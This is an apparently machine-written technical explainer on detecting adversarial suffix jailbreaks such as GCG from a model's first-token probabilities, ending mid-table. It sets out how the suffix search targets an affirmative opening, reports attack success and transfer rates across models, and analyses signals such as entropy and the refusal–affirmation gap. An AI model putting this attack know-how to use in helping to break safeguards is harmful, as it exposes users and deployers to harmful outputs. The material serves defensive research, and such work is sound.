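# Detecting adversarial suffix attacks on language models from their output token probabilities

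## Background: suffix attacks, token probabilities and how detectors are scored

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to make a language model comply when it would otherwise refuse. The string usually looks like noise to a person. Attackers find it with an automated search that works by changing the probabilities the model assigns to the opening words of its reply. Several research groups have tried to detect these attacks by reading the same probabilities while the model is answering and flagging the request if the probabilities look abnormal.

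### From logits to words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $l_j$ is the logit of token $j$, its probability is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{l_j}}{\sum_k e^{l_k}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The full set of probabilities at one position is the output distribution, and the logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability.

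Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "I", "Sure" and "The", with logits 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and their log-probabilities are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. The gaps between the log-probabilities are the same as the gaps between the logits because all three tokens share the same softmax denominator. Adding 10 to every logit would not change the probabilities. A monitor that receives only log-probabilities can therefore recover the differences between logits but not their absolute values.

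The model then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often from a shortlist such as the k most probable tokens (the top-k). The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it, so the reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A monitor can use the distribution over the first reply token as soon as the model has processed the prompt, before the user sees any of the reply.

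### What safety training does to the first words

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals often begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two such models 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The paper also compared each model with its base version, which had no safety training, by measuring the KL divergence (how much one probability distribution differs from another) between their token predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The two versions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

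The first few tokens of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Forcing its reply to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that figure to 2.1%. The safety-trained models almost never gave harmful answers on their own, but when given the first few tokens of one, they continued it more than half the time.

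Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found a narrower form of the same regularity. Across 50 harmful requests, every refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat began with the token "I". A refusal token is one that usually opens a refusal, and an affirmative token, such as "Sure" or "Here", is one that usually opens a compliant reply. Both labels are approximate, since "I" also opens many harmless replies.

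*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this concentration in the opening tokens as a known property of current models. It also describes a training method that moves the decision into an explicit assessment of the request, which the model writes before it answers. A monitor tuned to the first token of a reply would probably have to use a different part of the output for a model trained this way.

### The suffix attack

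Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the attack that became the standard test case, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG. The attacker fixes an affirmative opening as the target, for instance "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and looks for the suffix that minimises

$$-\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix}).$$

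The search uses the model's gradients to find promising token swaps, since they indicate how each swap would change the probability of the target opening. It tries these swaps, keeps the best and repeats. Targeting only the opening is enough because a model that has begun to agree tends to continue. The target restates the request because a suffix could easily obtain "Sure" alone by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

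With a separate suffix for each request, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 requests to the open model Vicuna-7B and on 56 of 100 to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The suffixes also worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked. Without a suffix, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of requests. On the project's web page, Zou and colleagues reported that they had told the companies before publishing. They expected some of the exact strings to stop working but doubted that providers could ever fully patch the underlying weakness.

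Later suffix attacks use different search methods but typically minimise the same loss (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *TrapSuffix*). Du and colleagues also note that a defender can assume little about the string itself. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, a twenty-token suffix can take over $10^{100}$ forms, and it need not resemble language. They conclude that trying to detect suffixes will ultimately fail and that developers should retrain the model instead. This argument is strong against detectors that look for telltale strings but weaker against those that use the reply's token probabilities, because the shared loss pushes those probabilities in a known direction whatever the suffix looks like.

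Detector papers seldom test on GCG alone. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to generate readable prefixes. PAIR has a second language model write a prompt and revise it until the target complies. PAP uses a model to rewrite the request as a persuasive appeal. Cipher attacks encode the request. PAIR, PAP and cipher attacks do not optimise the probability of a fixed opening to the response, so they may succeed without producing a signal that GCG produces.

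### How suffix attacks fare now

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, which Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, define as the share of request-and-suffix pairs that get the objectionable answer from the model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88%, partly because they measure different things. The 2023 paper that reports the 88% gives it for one shared suffix, scored on the requests used in the search, and gives the 56% above for a separate suffix per request.

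Results also depend on how attack success is judged. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) looked for refusal keywords in the reply, *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) used GPT-4 as the judge, and *AnchorRep* (2026) used a safety classifier called WildGuard. In all the results below, the attacker had full access to the target model's weights.

| Target model | Zou and colleagues | Mu and colleagues | Eddoubi and colleagues | *AnchorRep* |
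|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 98–100% | 91% | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56% | 58–64% | 40% | – |
| Mistral | – | – | 94% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 45% | – |
| DeepSeek-7B | – | – | 11% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | – | – | – | 5% |

The ranges for Mu and colleagues cover two suffix lengths. Results differ more between models than between papers. Llama-3-8B resists even an attacker who can compute its gradients, which *AnchorRep* attributes to Meta's safety training. *Sockpuppetting* likewise found that GCG did about as well on Gemma and Llama-3.1 as the request alone, though it warns that its version of GCG stops early and may be somewhat weak. Transfer between open models is inconsistent. None of the suffixes that Eddoubi and colleagues optimised on each of the other four models worked on Llama 2.

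The best evidence for recent commercial models comes from research on prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) optimised GCG strings on the small open model Qwen3-4B, kept the tasks on which these worked, and tried the strings on other models. The strings succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures apply only loosely to jailbreaks, because the attacker here wants the agent to take an unauthorised action rather than write something harmful.

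By contrast, *SALSA* (2026) reports a success rate close to 100% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, using a model trained to generate new suffixes from old ones that came from Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. In the same paper, plain GCG succeeded 21–43% of the time on three older open models. Generated suffixes may well keep working after the original method stops working, but the only commercial targets in *SALSA* are GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, and both are far behind the current frontier.

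Little published research measures suffix attacks on the newest commercial models, and a low success rate for suffixes transferred from a small open model does not show how often an attacker with better access would succeed. People who run open-weight models have the clearest need for a monitor, since anyone can optimise an attack against a copy of the model. Evidence on detectors also tends to come from open-weight models, because a detector is hard to test where attacks rarely succeed. For example, *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had 800 GCG prompts for testing on Llama 2 and 15 for GPT-4.

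### What a monitor can read

A model that reads a prompt also assigns a probability to each token in it, and a monitor can check these probabilities. Perplexity filters rely on the fact that a string of noise gets a very low probability.

A detector can also use the activations that the network's layers compute on the way to the logits. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a linear boundary cleanly separates harmful from harmless content in the activations at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, and Gu and colleagues argue that using them in real time typically adds considerable computation and delay.

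A monitor can also use the probabilities of the reply's tokens, which the model computes anyway. Unlike the prompt alone, they reflect how the model has responded to the request as well as how the request looks. Some of them can also be available outside the company that runs the model. Candogan and colleagues ran their detector on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without access to the complete logits. Token probabilities are less detailed than activations, however, because they reduce the whole network's processing to one list of numbers per position.

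### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each prompt a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a prompt counts as an attack. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that do. Lowering the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

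A detector might score five attacks at 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and ten harmless prompts at 0.80, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.55 catches four of the five attacks and flags one of the ten harmless prompts, so the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%. There are 50 ways to pair an attack with a harmless prompt, and the attack scores higher in 44 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. To avoid any false alarms on this set, the operator has to raise the threshold above 0.80, and the detector then catches only two attacks, or 40%.

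If the harmless prompt at 0.80 scored 0.99 instead, the AUC would fall to 0.84, which still looks respectable. But the true positive rate with no false alarms would drop from 40% to zero.

AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. The true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate is therefore more useful to anyone running a monitor. On a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day, even a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false alarms daily.

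An AUC below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than harmless prompts, when they should score higher. Reversing the scores would turn an AUC of 0.2 into 0.8, but the operator would have to know beforehand to reverse them. If the direction changes from one model or attack to the next, the operator can't safely decide whether to do so.

A detector's true positive rate also depends on which prompts a paper counts as attacks. Candogan and colleagues kept only prompts that had succeeded against the target model, so their true positive rate is the share of working jailbreaks that the detector flags. Detecting failed attempts as well would be harder and perhaps less useful, because a model about to refuse an attack may produce much the same opening probabilities as one refusing a plain harmful request.

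## How an optimised suffix changes the probabilities of the reply

GCG searches for a suffix that lowers a loss, the negative log-probability of an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is". Candogan and colleagues motivate their detector, SPD (single-pass detection), by working out how minimising this loss affects the rest of the output distribution when the target is a single token.

### The gradient of the attacker's loss

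Let $l_j$ and $p_j$ be the logit and the probability of token $j$ at the first position of the reply, and let $s$ be the target token, for instance "Sure". Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_s = -l_s + \log \sum_k e^{l_k}.$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $l_j$ is $e^{l_j} / \sum_k e^{l_k}$, which is simply $p_j$. The term $-l_s$ adds −1 to the derivative for the target and nothing to the others. The gradient is therefore

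$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial l_s} = p_s - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial l_j} = p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq s.$$

Since $p_s$ is below 1, the target's derivative is negative, so the loss falls when the target's logit rises. The other derivatives are positive, so the loss also falls when any other logit falls. A real target has several tokens, and its loss is the sum of one such term per token, each conditioned on the earlier target tokens.

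The three-token vocabulary from the previous section gives a feel for the sizes. With "Sure" as the target, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 subtracts the gradient from the logits:

| | "I" | "Sure" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.867 | −0.883 | 0.016 |
| Logit after | 3.133 | 2.883 | −0.016 |
| Probability before | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
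| Probability after | 0.549 | 0.427 | 0.024 |

"The" becomes more probable even though its logit falls slightly, because the logit of "I" falls much further and shrinks the softmax denominator that all three tokens share. Candogan and colleagues infer something similar for real vocabularies, where logits can fall while negative log-probabilities also get smaller.

The calculation assumes the attacker can set the logits directly, but the attacker can only change the prompt. Each token swap in the suffix alters the computation in every layer and can raise or lower any logit, as long as the target becomes more likely overall. Candogan and colleagues call their derivation an intuition, not a full proof. They also report the same shift in attacks that do not use this kind of optimisation, and the derivation does not cover those attacks.

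The gradient also would not explain a large fall in logits across the whole vocabulary. Its components add up to zero, so a direct step on the logits would leave their average unchanged. The step would lower each non-target logit in proportion to that token's probability, so nearly all of the fall would go to the likely tokens, especially the refusal token. The logit of a token with a probability of one in a million would hardly move. If every logit fell by the same amount, no probability would change.

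### The refusal–affirmation gap

On a harmful request, the target's main competitor is a refusal. The refusal–affirmation gap measures the distance between the two. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, define it at the first position of the reply as

$$\Delta = \max_{r \in R} l_r - \max_{a \in A} l_a,$$

where $R$ is a list of refusal tokens and $A$ a list of affirmative tokens, both drawn up from the first tokens of models' replies. A positive gap means that the leading refusal token is more probable than the leading affirmative one.

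The gap equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so a monitor that receives both tokens' log-probabilities can compute it from those alone. In the example above, the gradient step cuts the gap from 2 to 0.25, which lowers the odds of "I" against "Sure" from about 7.4:1 to about 1.3:1.

Li and Liu measured the gap on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They compared the base and aligned versions of three small models and gave both versions the same chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's). The last column below gives the median gap after alignment as odds.

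| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, aligned | Odds of refusal token against affirmative token, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | about 4 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | about 330,000 to 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | about 2.7 million to 1 |

Alignment widened the gap on 97.5–99.8% of the requests, depending on the model. Li and Liu present this as an empirical regularity, not a necessity. They also checked that refusals begin at the first position. With greedy decoding, the aligned models' first token was on the refusal list for 92.1–98.8% of the requests, and the exceptions were mostly longer preambles.

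The gap has the same direction in all three models, but its size varies widely. To make an affirmative token as likely as a refusal token, a suffix has to remove about 1.5 logit units on the median request to Qwen2.5-0.5B and almost ten times as much on Gemma-2-2B. A threshold on the gap chosen for one of these models would therefore make little sense on another. All three models have at most about two billion parameters, so the measurements give no direct evidence about the size of the gap in much larger ones.

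Once the gap is below zero, greedy decoding prefers the affirmative token to the refusal token. This usually, but not always, decides the reply. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the first token as a proxy for refusal, and checked this on pairs of prompts in which the model refused the original request and complied with a jailbroken version. In about 10% of the pairs, both replies began with the same word. A monitor that checks only the first word would detect no difference in those pairs, although the probabilities behind the word might still differ.

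### Why the first tokens carry the signal

The gap opens at the first position because, as Qi and colleagues found, safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. They attribute this partly to the example replies used in training, since people don't naturally write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. They also point to reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on replies the model itself produces. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, there is seldom a harmful opening to penalise.

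Qi and colleagues found the same concentration when they removed Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. The fine-tuned model's token probabilities differed most from the original model's at the first few tokens of the reply. After six gradient steps, the share of harmful requests that the model answered had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. A suffix changes the probabilities at the same few positions without changing the model's weights.

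By contrast, models trained with the method in *ShallowDefend* diverge from the versions without that training across the written assessment that precedes the answer. The divergence peaks near the token that records the decision, then fades.

For ordinary models, the first token's probability distribution carries a good deal of information about the reply. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) collected about 3,000 chats and sorted them into refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation. They then classified each chat by comparing its first-token log-probabilities with those of its three nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 99.4–99.7% on three small open models, 97.4% on GPT-4o and 97.9% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though the interfaces of the last two returned only the top 20 tokens. For two reasoning models, which normally write out their thinking before they answer, they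 inserted an empty thinking phase so that the next token would be the first of the reply.

Kainan and Zychlinski showed that a refusal is easy to recognise from the distribution over the first output token, but they did not test any attacks, so their result does not show the same for jailbreaks. The signal is also not specific to safety. Some harmless prompts landed near the refusals because they lacked necessary information, such as a request to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it. A request for a Black Forest cake recipe also moved towards the refusals when a system prompt forbade the model to give one.

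### How the suffix reaches the first token

A chat system wraps the user's text in a chat template before passing it to the model, so a few template tokens sit between the suffix and the reply. The model computes its first output distribution at the last of these tokens. The suffix can influence that distribution only through attention, the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

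Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested how much jailbreaks depend on this route. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Google's small model Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks from the resulting prompts. Blocking attention to the suffix from the template tokens consistently made these attacks fail, while blocking attention to the suffix from later parts of the reply did so only occasionally.

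The suffix does more than supply an affirmative first word such as "Sure". When Ben-Tov and colleagues started the reply with an affirmative opening themselves and blocked the same route again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. They also ran the reverse experiment on 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks that shared an instruction. In most cases, copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one was enough to make the failed attack succeed.

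They then measured how strongly the suffix dominates the last template token. In each layer, the attention output $y$ at that token is a sum of contributions $y_i$ from the tokens before it. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix, is

$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\right) \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

The dominance scores of all the groups add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the instruction contributes (1, −1), so the output is (4, 0). The suffix then has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the instruction has 0.25. The second components, 1 and −1, cancel and do not affect the scores.

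Ben-Tov and colleagues computed these scores for 30 harmful instructions with different kinds of suffix and averaged them over the upper half of the layers. The comparison suffixes included random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak that demands that the reply start affirmatively. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the others. In some layers they accounted for nearly all the attention output, and the harmful instruction contributed almost nothing. Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to have higher dominance.

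This makes the first output distribution a sensible place to look for attacks, since the model computes it exactly where the suffix has its strongest effect. *Any-Depth Alignment* similarly found that the tokens of the assistant header carry a much clearer signal of harmfulness than the last token of the reply so far. But dominance is a property of activations, so two suffixes with equally high dominance could produce quite different output probabilities, one sharp and the other flat. Most of the detailed analysis comes from Gemma2-2B, with the main results checked on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

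### The internal refusal direction

Other research looks at what the suffix removes from the activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. They call the resulting vector the refusal direction, and they found one in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

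*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions in much the same way from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked them with the same two interventions.

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B Chat with no suffix, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the instructions with no suffix or a random one. With the adversarial suffix, they pointed much less strongly that way and resembled the activations for harmless instructions. The result with the random suffix rules out the possibility that any string of noise would have the same effect.

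The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix, which agrees with the results on dominance. The model computes its logits from the final activations, so an input that weakens the refusal direction should lower the logits of refusal tokens and narrow the refusal–affirmation gap.

The evidence for this step is limited. Arditi and colleagues note that they analysed only one suffix on one model. They also cite earlier work in which adversarial suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. The two findings are compatible if harmfulness and refusal have separate representations. A model could then still represent a request as harmful but be unlikely to refuse it. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found GCG ineffective on both models it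 studied, so it used suffixes from another collection. It traced effects on the models' refusal features to critical tokens within those suffixes.

### The logits and entropy that SPD's designers observed

Candogan and colleagues took one request, for instructions on building a bomb, and plotted the logits of all the possible first tokens of the reply with and without a GCG suffix. Adding the suffix shifted the whole distribution of logits towards lower values.

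This is a single example. Any part of the shift that was common to all the logits did not change the probabilities. SPD's classifier uses the negative logarithms of the highest token probabilities, so only changes in the logits relative to each other affect it.

Their other observation concerns the entropy of the first output distribution, which is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

First-token entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measures it on sets of 250 prompts. The paper shifts the logits before applying the softmax to avoid numerical errors, and this shift does not change the entropy.

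In a random sample of 1,000 benign and attacked prompts, Candogan and colleagues found higher first-token entropy for the attacked ones. One or two tokens usually had a high probability after a benign prompt, and more did after an attacked prompt.

Candogan and colleagues compared the logits for a harmful request with and without a suffix, but they compared the entropy for attacks with that for unrelated harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and QNLI, a set of short factual questions. Some of the difference in entropy could therefore come from the kind of question rather than the attack. Comparing the entropy for each harmful request with and without its suffix, and with a random suffix as Arditi and colleagues did, would better isolate the attack's effect.

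### Why entropy can rise when the search should lower it

Higher entropy is a surprising result of this search. The loss is lowest when the target has a probability of 1, and the entropy of the reply's first word would then be zero.

The path to that point is not a steady decline, however. Suppose that a refusal token and an affirmative token share all the probability. The gap then determines everything else:

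| Refusal–affirmation gap | Probability of refusal | Probability of affirmation | First-token confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.58 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.09 |

Entropy rises as the suffix closes the gap, peaks when the two tokens are equally likely, and then falls. First-token confidence, the probability of the most likely first token, falls and then rises. A search that continued to the bottom row would produce a distribution as sharp as the original refusal's.

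Many attacks probably stop earlier. Mu and colleagues describe GCG as updating its tokens until the attack succeeds, and success does not require a large lead in probability. Candogan and colleagues set the temperature to zero (greedy decoding), so an affirmative token could be chosen however small its lead. *AmpleGCG* (2024) found many suffixes that succeeded at relatively high loss, and some low-loss suffixes that failed because the first token was still more likely to begin a refusal. An attack that stops soon after the affirmative token becomes the most likely would leave the model near the middle of the table, where refusal and compliance are both still likely.

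How researchers assemble their test sets could add to this. Generating GCG suffixes takes a lot of compute, so Candogan and colleagues used some of them on more than one request and transferred attacks between models. Their GCG collection contains 2,042 prompts but only 551 different suffixes. A suffix that made "Sure" almost certain on its original request may leave it less certain on another.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, also attribute high entropy to a conflict between trained refusals and compliance. They collected replies to 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four Llama and Qwen models and averaged the entropy over all the tokens of each reply. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.48 for safe replies and 1.16 for harmful ones. The differences on the other three models were smaller but in the same direction. Tokens that signalled willingness to help had higher entropy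 than tokens that acknowledged a risk.

These figures are only weak evidence of a conflict. Refusals are formulaic, while a long, specific answer allows more choices of wording at almost every position. A harmless answer of the same length might therefore have just as much entropy as a harmful one. The comparison shows that refusals are unusually predictable, but it doesn't establish whether the replies to successful attacks are more uncertain than harmless answers.

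Entropy can also rise for other reasons. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found lower first-token confidence on jailbreaks than on harmless prompts, and attributed this to confusion in the model. Its examples on a Llama 7B model include the cipher attack, which involves no search for a likely opening, so stopping a search early cannot explain the low confidence there. A prompt unlike anything in the training data might spread the probability over more possible first tokens, and a suffix of random-looking tokens could have the same effect.

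If refusal and compliance are competing, the most probable tokens should include openings of both kinds, such as "I" and "Sure", and the gap should be close to zero. The probability should instead spread over tokens that have little to do with either if the input is just strange. Recording the gap and the entropy throughout a search would distinguish between the two explanations and show how many attacks go past the midpoint between refusal and compliance. Some optimised attacks may well do so, because Chen and colleagues found that AutoDAN prompts produced higher first-token confidence on Vicuna than harmless prompts did.

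## Flagging an attack from one number at the first token

The simplest monitor computes one number from the model's probability distribution for the first output token and compares it with a threshold. The operator also has to decide which side of the threshold counts as an attack. This is hard because a suffix may leave the probability split between refusal and compliance, or it may concentrate nearly all of it on an affirmative token.

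### Four candidate signals

Let $p_j$ be the probability of token $j$ at the first position of the reply, $R$ a list of refusal tokens, and $A$ a list of affirmative tokens.

| Signal | Formula |
|---|---|
| First-token confidence | $C = \max_j p_j$ |
| Entropy | $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ |
| Total refusal-token probability | $P_R = \sum_{r \in R} p_r$ |
| Refusal–affirmation gap | $\Delta = \max_{r \in R} \log p_r - \max_{a \in A} \log p_a$ |

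Confidence and entropy don't depend on which tokens are likely, so they work for any model or language without a word list. For the same reason, they can't distinguish a confident refusal from a confident "Sure". The other two signals can, but only if their word lists suit the model.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses "I" as the refusal token for Llama-3.1-8B but needs both "I" and "As" for Qwen3-8B, which often begins refusals with "As a language model". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal on Llama-3.2-3B by the log-probability of the opening "I can't", and has to add up two versions of it because straight and curly apostrophes produce different tokens.

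Longer lists reduce the dependence on any one token. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses the same eight refusal tokens and eight compliance tokens for every model, and pools the logits in each list with log-sum-exp, the log of the sum of their exponentials. The difference between the two pooled values is the log of the ratio of the lists' total probabilities, whereas Li and Liu's gap compares only the leading token from each list. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) computes a similar margin from 26 refusal entries and 21 compliance entries. It breaks phrases such as "Step 1" into separate tokens and ignores their order. Its robustness checks suggest that this simplification does little harm.

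### A worked example

The following probabilities are invented. They describe a model with a vocabulary of five entries, the last of which stands for all other tokens.

| | I | Sorry | Sure | Here | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful request | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Barely successful attack | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Harmless request | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.079 |
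| Strongly successful attack | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The four signals have the following values when "I" and "Sorry" are the refusal tokens and "Sure" and "Here" are the affirmative tokens. Entropy is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| | Confidence | Entropy | Refusal-token probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful request | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.980 | 5.25 |
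| Barely successful attack | 0.45 | 1.30 | 0.350 | −0.41 |
| Harmless request | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.021 | −3.40 |
| Strongly successful attack | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.006 | −5.27 |

For example, the gap for the barely successful attack is log(0.30/0.45), or −0.41. The model would answer under greedy decoding, but "I" is still a close second.

In every column, the harmless request falls between the two attacks, so no one-sided threshold on any of the four signals catches both attacks without flagging the harmless request. For example, a rule that flags entropy above 1.1 catches the barely successful attack but misses the strong one. A rule that flags entropy below 0.5 catches the strong attack, but it misses the barely successful one and also flags the refused request.

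A two-sided rule, such as flagging entropy below 0.5 or above 1.1, would work on this table but would raise false alarms at both ends on real harmless prompts, which vary far more. A factual question may have only one natural first word, while a request for a story may have dozens.

The refusal-based signals work less well on strong attacks than on attacks that leave a substantial probability of refusal. The model gives refusal tokens a probability of 0.006 after the strong attack and 0.021 after the harmless request. This difference is too small to be useful, because the probability also varies among harmless prompts.

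### How well refusal tokens work alone

Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, tested using refusal tokens to recognise toxic prompts. They argue that even when a model answers a toxic prompt, it often gives refusal a higher probability than it would after a harmless one. To measure this directly, they sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 to each of 200 prompts and counted the refusals. Because sampling is far too slow for live use, they then replaced it with the total probability of refusal tokens at the first position.

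In practice they scored prompts by the logit of a single refusal token, since logits worked better than probabilities. On 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, "I" was the most useful of the three tokens they tried:

| Token | True positive rate at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 47% | 31% | 24% |
| "Cannot" | 45% | 13% | 10% |
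| "Sorry" | 30% | 9% | 5% |

These figures are rough because there were only 100 harmless prompts, so the 1% column allows one false alarm and the 0.1% column allows none. On the full ToxicChat test set, with 4,721 harmless and 362 toxic prompts, the logit of "Cannot" detected 34.0% of toxic prompts at a 1% false positive rate and 8.3% at 0.1%. Its accuracy at the best threshold was 94.6%, but a detector that flagged nothing would score about 93% because toxic prompts are rare in the set.

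Only 91 of these 362 toxic prompts were jailbreaks, and Hu and colleagues did not test optimised suffixes. Such suffixes should be harder to detect this way, because the search that produces them tends to lower the logits of refusal tokens. A monitor that receives only log-probabilities also could not exactly reproduce the method.

The gap is similarly inconsistent across models. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) reports that it predicts whether a model will refuse with an AUC of 0.98 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 on Qwen3-4B, 0.80 on Mistral-7B and 0.66 on Qwen2.5-7B. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the log-probability of "I can't" reaches 0.764, although that phrase opens about 88% of the model's refusals. Detecting an attack is also harder than predicting a refusal, because the model answers both successful attacks and harmless requests, and a detector has to tell them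 apart.

### Free Jailbreak Detection

The best-documented detector of this kind is Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD). Chen and colleagues based it on their finding that models are less confident in the first token of their response to a jailbreak than to a harmless prompt. FJD makes two adjustments to widen this difference, and flags a prompt when the adjusted confidence falls below a threshold.

The first adjustment puts a short affirmative instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the user's prompt. Chen and colleagues expected this to raise the model's confidence on harmless prompts and to have less effect on jailbreaks, which already take up most of the model's attention. They found some support for this on Vicuna-7B, where the instruction contributed more to the first token of the reply when the prompt was harmless.

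The other adjustment is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number $\tau$ before the softmax. If $d_j$ is the distance by which the logit of token $j$ falls short of the highest logit, the scaled confidence is

$$C_\tau = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-d_j/\tau}}.$$

A higher temperature lowers the confidence for every prompt, but by different amounts. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of three logits:

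| Logits | Distances from the top | Confidence at $\tau = 1$ | Confidence at $\tau = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
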